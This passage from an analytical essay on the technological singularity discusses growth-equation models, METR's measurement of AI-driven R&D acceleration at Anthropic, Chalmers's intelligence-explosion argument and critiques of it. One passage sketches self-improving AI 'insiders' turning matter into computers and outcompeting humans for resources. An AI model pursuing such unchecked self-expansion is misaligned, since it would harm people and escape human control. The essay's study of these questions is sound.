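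The mechanism behind the curve had broken down some thirty years before the population itself fell behind. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby could still publish an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Newkey-Burden dates the fall below the curve to around 1993, while Willms has the population slightly ahead in 1994. The population stayed ahead for so long because it had started above the curve, and because the curve required growth of only about 1.5 per cent in 1960, which the world exceeded. The required rate rose to 3 per cent a year by 1994 and more than 14 per cent by 2020, when the actual rate was about 1 per cent.

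The old data also left the date more uncertain than the published margin suggests. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a curve that reaches infinity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits reasonably well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the history with data up to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth from about 1700, which extrapolates to infinity in 2030. The past pattern therefore seems to have been real, and extrapolating it can still give a date in the near future, long after growth stopped following the curve.

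It is not clear how seriously von Foerster meant any of this. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). Rocha says he wanted to show that humanity should regulate its own population instead of waiting for the planet's limits to do so. But MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reports from von Foerster's archive that he wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science* before learning that the letter was a joke.

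We therefore learn little from the passing of the date. The forecast's margin of error extended to 2032, and population figures had refuted it decades earlier. Von Foerster and his colleagues had also made the forecast conditional on the population growing "as it has grown", which it did not. The more useful lesson is that in 1960 a curve that had fitted two millennia of growth, with a plausible mechanism behind it, was about to fail, and nothing in the fit indicated this.

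### The speed-up series and the two clocks

In von Foerster's formula, each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before the date when the population becomes infinite. From the middle of 2025, the population would have had to double in less time than a pregnancy takes. A well-known argument about AI has the same pattern. Yudkowsky put it into a few lines in 1996, and Hutter (2012) quotes it in *Can Intelligence Explode?* and traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI.

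Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people design the computers. AI systems then take over the research. They too need two years of work for each doubling, but they think at the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years. The systems now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time is

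2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The running totals are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years. Each step covers half the remaining time to year 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This pattern follows the same growth equation, with p = 2 and k = 0.25.

Hutter observes that if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, and that progress would speed up, whereas most people expect it to slow down. But the argument assumes that only thinking time delays a new computer. If each generation also needed one month in a factory, however fast its designers thought, then after a dozen doublings the thinking would take hardly any time but the month would remain. Speed would then double about once a month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year. This growth is exponential, so speed would never become infinite.

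Without such a delay, the doublings soon become impossibly fast. The twenty-first takes about a minute, and the forty-seventh takes less than a microsecond. Light travels less than 300 metres in that time, so no signal could cross a large factory site before the next machine was due. Hutter also thinks that physics probably prevents a strict mathematical singularity, although he would regard a planet turned into the best possible computer as a reasonable approximation to one.

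Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, which raises the question of who observes it. He considers AI researchers who are themselves software inside the computers they are improving, and calls them insiders. Each doubling of computing speed takes them two years by their own clock, so a hundred doublings take two hundred years. By that clock, speed grows exponentially but never becomes infinite at any finite date. Hutter asks whether insiders could feel an explosion at all if everything around them sped up equally.

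Outsiders would not be reliable observers either, because they would notice the machines getting faster but then lose track of what the insiders were doing. Hutter suspects that an ever more intelligent society might look more and more like noise to them, since perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random data. He wonders whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one. Part of his answer is to separate a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, much as Vinge separated faster minds from better ones.

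Whether the speed-up series reaches infinity therefore depends on whose clock we use. Similarly, at the event horizon of a black hole, the equations give infinite values in one set of coordinates but not in another. Whichever clock we use, the change could still be harmful. Hutter expects people outside to lose the competition for resources if the insiders keep turning more matter into computers.

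### Explosions that stay finite

Growth can also accelerate forever without becoming infinite on any date. Kendiukhov gives an example in which the relative growth rate of AI rises with the logarithm of its level instead of with a power of it. Successive doubling times are then roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each is shorter than the one before, as in the speed-up series, but these fractions shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit. The level of AI therefore stays finite on every date, although it eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential.

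In a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. A Type I explosion can occur if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology keeps improving at a steady exponential rate, since each improvement makes the machines better at producing more machines. A Type II explosion can occur if machines also take over the production of ideas, so that better technology speeds up the improvement of technology itself. "Explosive growth" may refer to either type, but only Type II contains a singularity in the mathematical sense.

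Kendiukhov makes a different distinction, between a weak singularity, when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong singularity, when machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. A weak singularity does not require an explosion. It could happen as in Sandberg's linear case or, as Kendiukhov notes, even while growth was slowing.

His model has two stages. In the first, human engineers of constant ability improve AI, and its processor performance, which he uses to measure it, grows exponentially. He assumes that performance doubles every 18 months and that the human brain has 100 times the computing power of the best machine. Machines then match the brain in about ten years, which is the weak singularity. In the second stage, AI improves itself, p jumps from 1 to 2, and the strong singularity follows about two years and two months later.

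Kendiukhov presents the twelve-year total only as an illustration. The estimates he cites for the brain's computing power differ by a factor of more than 100 billion, but a tenfold error shifts the date by less than five years in the exponential stage. The choice of p matters far more. If p rose only to 1.1 at the handover, with the growth rate unchanged at that moment, the second stage would last about 22 years. With p = 1.01, it would last more than 200. We cannot infer the right value from today's growth, because the model gives the same exponential for as long as people do the engineering. Kendiukhov suggests watching for growth to start rising above its exponential trend before machines reach the human level, as they gradually take over parts of the work.

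Kendiukhov prefers the strong definition because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold on the way, so nobody has to agree on one. He argues that a strong singularity therefore implies every other kind, which is not quite true, because a quantity on its way to infinity never reaches an inflexion point. The larger problem is that he accepts that physical limits would stop AI from becoming infinite, so his strong singularity, though exactly defined, cannot happen. His weak singularity can happen, but dating it requires a way to compare machine intelligence with human intelligence.

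### Where a model stops applying

A model gives meaningless results after the date at which it reaches infinity. When p = 2, the formula gives x = −10 in year 11. Von Foerster's formula, after its own such date, contains a fractional power of a negative number, which has no real value. The formula also fails for the distant past. He and his colleagues calculated that it places the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. This shows that the formula holds only for a limited stretch of history, and its infinity should likewise be read as a sign that it has been extended too far.

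Kendiukhov defends the infinity as a useful idealisation. He quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard such infinities as signs of an abrupt change of regime, as when water boils. This view has some merit, because a quantity that follows a hyperbolic curve but cannot become infinite must leave the curve before the infinite date. The date is therefore a deadline for some kind of change, but we cannot tell from it how early the change will come or which way it will go. World population left its curve decades before the deadline, as its growth rate gradually declined. An AI system could leave its curve because it ran out of energy or chips, or because somebody switched it off.

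A singularity that can occur must therefore involve only finite numbers. Hutter describes one candidate from the economist Robin Hanson, who sees history as a series of periods of exponential growth, with a jump to a faster rate between each. By Hanson's estimates, the economy doubled every 250,000 years among early hunters, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since the industrial revolution, and superhuman machines might shorten the doubling time to a month or a week. Nothing becomes infinite in this account, and economists could recognise the jump from ordinary statistics.

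The prediction horizon has no equivalent in a growth equation. The x in the equation stands for computers, output or people, and no term represents a forecaster or what she can foresee. The equation also has no term for the depth of the change in human life that Kurzweil has in mind.

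## Whether measured trends can test the claim

We learn about the world from a growth equation only when someone measures the quantity in it and the result could contradict the claim being made. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a claim is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "There will be a singularity" fails this test as it stands. If a singularity has not happened by 2100, it may still happen in 2200, so no observation on any date could show the claim to be false, even though people might one day see that it was true.

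A dated forecast can be tested only if people can agree on whether the event has happened. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 sets no threshold for the singularity, so in 2046 he and a critic could look at the same world and both claim to have been right. An operational definition would prevent this by specifying the threshold in advance.

Vinge came closer to a test in 1993, when he said that a flattening of hardware performance in the early 2000s would be a sign that no singularity was coming. Processor clock speeds levelled off at about that time, but the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. Clock speeds levelled off mainly because faster chips ran too hot, whereas Vinge had named a failure to automate design work as the cause. So even when a forecaster says what would count against his prediction, people can still disagree about which measure he meant.

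### Kurzweil's law and its milestones

According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, biological and technological evolution use the products of each stage to build the next, so each stage arrives sooner. As part of his evidence, he plots measurements of how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy. The curve rises through five technologies, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. It could have flattened when engineers reached the limits of vacuum tubes, but it did not. However, the curve measures only the price of calculation, which is a small part of what the law covers.

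He charts the longer history using milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events get shorter toward the present.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled lists of such milestones himself, became one of the chart's main critics. He objected that people had chosen the milestones by judging what was important. This matters because people know the recent past in more detail. Suppose someone lists one great event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps are 900 million years, 90 million years and so on, and the points form a straight line. A monk who made the same kind of list in 1500 would have drawn the same line,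 with the gaps shrinking to nothing in 1500.

Kurzweil replied that he had combined fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and that the trend appeared despite their disagreements. This is a fair answer to the charge that one person picked convenient events, but it does not remove a bias that all the compilers share, and all of them were looking back from roughly the same moment. A stricter test would fix the rule for choosing milestones first and then check whether the next ones occur at the predicted times.

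Modis also argued that growth in nature follows S-curves, which look exponential early on. Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he says that a new technology takes over when an old one is exhausted, so the whole succession stays exponential. They disagree about whether there will always be a next technology, and past successions cannot settle that. Kurzweil's reply also makes the law harder to refute, because if a curve flattens, a defender can say that the next technology has not arrived yet, unless he has said beforehand how long the wait may be.

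### Looking for a singularity in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus treated the singularity as a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth, driven by computing and AI. He then worked out which changes should appear in ordinary economic statistics if a singularity were approaching.

The effect of cheaper computing on growth depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs. If substitution is easy, firms buy more and more computing as its price falls, owners of capital receive a growing share of income, and growth speeds up. If computers are a poor substitute, cheap computing makes calculation a trivial cost, and the economy can grow only as fast as the inputs that are still scarce.

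Nordhaus derived seven tests from this reasoning, including whether productivity growth is speeding up and whether capital's share of income is rising. By his count, two tests pointed towards a singularity and five did not. When he extrapolated the two positive trends, the singularity was still about a century or more away, and he concluded that it was not near.

Each of these tests could have come out the other way, which makes them better evidence than a chart of milestones. However, his data predate the recent AI boom, and the tests would probably detect an intelligence explosion late, because AI systems could be improving one another quickly inside a few companies while national productivity barely moved.

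### Five metrics and a countdown

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a web essay from early 2026, shows how easily curve-fitting can produce a date for the singularity. It fits a hyperbola to each of five series: scores on a language-model test, the amount of AI output a dollar buys, the intervals between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The resulting date is a Tuesday in 2034, and the essay includes a countdown in milliseconds.

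The essay is partly a joke, and its author explains how he got the date. When he fitted all five series together, the best date was always the latest one the search allowed, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity far in the future is almost a straight line. He then looked for any series that fitted a particular date better than later ones, and found only the count of papers. One of the other series had just two data points, which a curve with two adjustable numbers can always fit exactly. After a reader found three wrong test scores, he corrected them and the date did not change, because the scores had never affected it.

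The author concludes that human excitement, not machine ability, is heading for a singularity. Even this conclusion is too strong, because the number of papers about a subject cannot become infinite either. The formula reaches infinity at some date whatever the data, so fitting it can only determine which date.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, tested a hyperbola against other curves. The institute fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the record on each of four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures. The best description overall was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one, two to three times as steep, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

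A change from one straight line to a steeper one is an acceleration, but it does not approach infinity. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. It also found no acceleration on the fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. The three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which lets companies train models intensively.

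### The pace inside one company

To test for an intelligence explosion, researchers need to know whether AI is speeding up AI development, and most of the evidence is private. The fullest outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

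The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the result that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that, for well-specified tasks, the pace is roughly double what it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

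The number depends a good deal on which models are included and how the analysis is done. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the result was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The choice of tests may matter too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks that models do independently, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

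Ability also has no natural unit like a tonne or a dollar, and the meaning of a point on an index depends on the questions in the index. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep the models in the same order but show a larger acceleration, and compressing it could make the acceleration disappear. So the figure of 1.9 describes progress on one reasonable scale and cannot show that intelligence itself is growing 1.9 times as fast.

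The cause of the acceleration is harder to find than its pace is to measure. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute (the computing power it uses to train models) was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

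METR has reason to be wary of such ratings. Its experiments with software developers found that AI tools made tasks take 19 per cent longer in early 2025 (METR, 2026). In a later round, developers from the original group seemed to take 18 per cent less time with the tools, but the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The gain may have been much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Another measure is the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

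Outsiders cannot check much of METR's assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details might help other companies go faster. That may be a sound reason for secrecy, but in science others must be able to examine the evidence, and here they mostly have to trust METR's judgement.

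### A doubling, and what caused it

Anthropic's criterion is that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In August 2026, as Benzinga (2026) reported, the company did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. But it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic still did not consider the criterion met.

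METR's later figure does not clearly contradict this. It compares the pace of progress with last year's, while the criterion requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.18. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast, which falls short of the criterion. At the top of METR's interval, where the pace rises to 2.8, the same calculation gives a speed-up of just over 2. And if the pace would have slowed to 0.9 without AI, perhaps because new ideas were becoming harder to find, then a pace of 1.9 already meets the criterion.

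Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without AI, so people who accept all the measurements can still disagree. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

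The capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models from late November. Once models answer nearly every question in a test correctly, their scores level off even if the models keep improving, so an acceleration could look like a slowdown.

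### When acceleration sustains itself

Even an undisputed doubling would not show whether progress will keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. They ask how strongly an improvement in algorithms affects later improvement, and identify two routes. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help find still better algorithms.

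They express the strength of each route as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of algorithms raised the rate of new improvements by 0.3 per cent directly and by 0.5 per cent through more capable AI. The total would be 0.8, and relative growth would slow unless people kept adding researchers or chips. If the effect through AI rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.1, and relative growth would speed up by itself. This total corresponds to p in the growth equation, so the threshold is again 1.

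Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate from the available data. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on AI engineers' reports of their own gains. Over ten points, research would become about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent, and about four times as productive at 15 per cent. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak for now, but has been getting stronger and may cross the threshold soon.

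Their estimate relies partly on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for answering the question. It is also compatible with METR's finding, for two reasons. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, even if no faster than before, while Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if it stopped growing. And a company can double its pace with AI's help and then stay at the new speed.

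### Which senses have a test

The claim that change is accelerating can be tested once someone specifies what is supposed to be accelerating, and the result depends on what they choose. Epoch found acceleration in mathematics and programming, while Nordhaus did not find it in productivity.

The intelligence explosion is now partly testable too. Researchers can measure how much AI contributes to AI research, how much of that work it does alone, and whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. So far the contribution seems large. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. Nobody can measure an infinite rate of progress, but people can tell when growth falls below a curve that leads to one.

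If people agreed on a fixed list of tasks, researchers could test for superintelligence by comparing machines with the best people on those tasks. Kurzweil's transformation of human life is much harder to test because it has no threshold. A single successful forecast of the future after the singularity would refute the claim that this future is absolutely unpredictable, but nobody could check the forecast until afterwards. Researchers could test a weaker claim now, that the horizon of prediction is moving closer, by recording forecasts every year and checking whether five-year forecasts are becoming less accurate.

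A positive result for one sense does not establish the others without a further premise. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve quickly at the narrow skills of AI research but less at the broader work that matters to the economy. The feedback test could then be positive while Nordhaus's tests stayed negative. The reverse could happen if robots took over most factory work and output soared while people still designed the robots.

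## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

Measurements can show what machines contribute to AI research now, but the claim that they will go on to surpass us by a wide margin rests on an argument that Good gave in a few sentences in 1965. In 2010 Chalmers split the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which surveys criticisms of the idea, still calls his version the influential philosophical defence.

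### From AI to AI++

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs as follows:

1. AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
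3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, or slightly later.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers takes care not to define it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because the argument would then amount to little more than the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. The time limits are deliberately loose. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

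Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone wondering about it would live on such a planet, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. In his reply to critics, Chalmers accepted that the premise should rest mainly on the simulation argument.

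He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, to avoid a dispute about whether such a machine would really think. A machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because, as he points out, getting better at conceiving children does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. He expects machine learning to be extendible, because programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm.

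### The proportionality thesis

The third premise leads to the explosion, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and that the best machine they can design scores 110. That machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than people, so its own best design is at least 10 per cent better than theirs and scores at least 121. The next scores at least 133.1, and the forty-ninth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as a person. The thesis therefore only has to hold for long enough to produce machines far more intelligent than people. But the series can't start unless people can design a machine more intelligent than themselves, so a best machine that scored 95 would not be enough.

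Suppose that the gains halve, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on. The scores are 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and they never reach 122. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the series never reaches superintelligence. Nothing in Good's argument as he wrote it distinguishes this series from the explosive one.

Shrinking gains do not always impose a ceiling. If the gains were 10 per cent, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5 and so on, the scores would eventually pass any number, but they would take about 620 generations to double. So the third premise depends on how fast the gains shrink and on how long each generation takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that in such a series ability becomes infinite at a definite date only if the gains add up to infinity while the generation times add up to a finite total. If the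 generations shorten quickly, small gains can be enough, but otherwise even enormous gains are not. Chalmers's argument does not require infinite ability. If superintelligence means a hundredfold gain and "within decades" means thirty years, it requires intelligence to grow by about 17 per cent a year.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as exceeding the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out such a series. This keeps the argument valid, but an opponent can now deny that machines meeting the definition will keep appearing. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the argument might largely depend on it.

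His own evidence for it is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed: Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with little support, though they do not show that it is false.

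A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody in which a "superteacher" is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this, since a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably turn out pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can do. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if machine design is different, the reason must lie in facts about machine design.

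### Why the gains might shrink

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the most detailed case that they will. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim of such extraordinary growth starts out improbable, so it needs unusually strong evidence.

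Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that this difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so handing the research to machines would not remove it.

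Bottlenecks are a separate difficulty, because improving AI involves mining, power generation and building factories as well as thinking. If engineers made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and could not speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process would run only ten times as fast. But such a bottleneck limits the speed of progress, not how far it can go. Research that ran ten times as fast would fit a century's work into a decade, which may be fast enough to meet Chalmers's generous time limits.

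Physical limits restrict how far progress can go. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

Thorstad's last objection is that more computing power improves performance surprisingly little. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

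Some of this is a bigger problem for Bostrom than for Chalmers. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen, and becomes infinite at eighteen. The model assumes that improvement gets easier as the machine gets more intelligent. Bostrom based this assumption on the idea that a roughly constant research effort could sustain something like Moore's law, which the eighteenfold increase in effort contradicts. Growth of 17 per cent a year is a much smaller claim, but the difficulty of finding new ideas could also prevent it.

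In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines of superhuman intelligence within thirty or forty years, but doubted that this would lead to accelerating growth in their intelligence. He argues that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Neural networks, for example, had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved the method by which they learned. People likewise find it easier to learn a skill than to become better at learning in general. Walsh's example is now dated, because AI systems contribute a good deal to AI research, as METR found at Anthropic. His distinction is still relevant, since Chalmers's thesis concerns the link between the two abilities.

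Walsh also denies that the human level is a special point at which growth must take off. He argues that saying we are clever enough to design the machine that starts the explosion assumes what needs proving. Chalmers offers independent reasons for thinking that we can take the first step, but they mostly concern building AI and improving it a little, which may not be enough to start an explosion.

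Walsh also objects on the basis of the theory of computation. Computers cannot solve some problems at all, and others grow harder too quickly for even exponentially improving computers to keep up. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who has also accused believers in the singularity of relying on faith, argues similarly that an ordinary computer could never create a machine of a higher computational class. Chalmers answers that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so there could be plenty of room above Einstein within it. A machine could be far more intelligent than we are, and so count as a superintelligence, without solving problems that no computer can solve.

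### What reinvested intelligence earns

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction suggests a way to quantify the dispute. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats intelligence as something a machine can invest to gain more intelligence, and asks what return the investment earns. He considers a chain of improvements that dies out, one that explodes, and one in which each improvement leads to only slightly more than one other, so that the economy speeds up gradually.

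The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others. The reaction took two minutes to double because it depended on the small share of neutrons that uranium releases after a delay. If the immediate neutrons had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI system that can improve itself by rewriting its software would likewise improve much faster than one that must wait for a new chip factory.

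Yudkowsky accepts that exponentially more computing power gives only linear gains in chess, but adds that programmers have also improved the programs. Deep Blue performed 11.8 billion operations a second and had a chess rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on a computer about a fifth as fast. Thorstad's figures on computing power leave out such gains, which an AI researcher could make without new chips. Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution is more speculative. Humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and seem to be far more than four times as capable. But people also have language and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, so brain size can't explain the whole difference.

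He argues more convincingly that people with essentially the same brains have done all the research so far, and that none of them could use their discoveries to make those brains faster or larger. Falling research productivity therefore does not by itself show that self-improving researchers would slow down.

Thorstad's own example illustrates this. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is only a little over four doublings. Suppose the researchers had been programs, and their number had grown in step with transistor counts. Research effort would then have doubled about 21 times, when about four doublings were enough to keep Moore's law going. Progress would have sped up even though ideas were getting harder to find and no researcher had become cleverer. This calculation overstates what the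 programs could have added, because the real effort included laboratories and equipment that a program cannot copy. Still, it shows that Thorstad needs a stronger premise than the one he defends, namely that ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds to research effort.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which software progress explodes if and only if the combined returns from better AI, after allowing for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, exceed the usual threshold of 1.

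### Three loops instead of one

Good wrote about machines designing machines, but today's AI systems depend on software, chip design and chip factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, treat these as three feedback loops that could produce three kinds of explosion. In a software explosion, AI improves only its own algorithms and data. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, AI and robots also build the factories and make the chips.

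| Type of explosion | Main delay | Rough chance that progress would accelerate | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | A trillionfold |
| AI-technology | Many months to produce enough new chips | 75% | A million times more than that |
| Full-stack | Years to build new factories | 90% | A further 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

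The percentages are the judgements of Davidson and colleagues, who call them very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. The last column refers to effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. The 50 per cent in the first row reflects an estimate that each doubling of research effort on software yields 1.2 doublings of output, just above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

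Their analysis answers part of Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate, the chip loops may still be strong enough, though the explosion would start more slowly. They also think it very unlikely now that a machine could go from human level to superintelligence in minutes or hours, because training a new model takes about three months. But they come close to agreeing with Thorstad that ability grows slowly with computing power. They estimate that a trillionfold gain from software would amount to only about four advances as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. They expect an explosion only because computing power might grow so fast.

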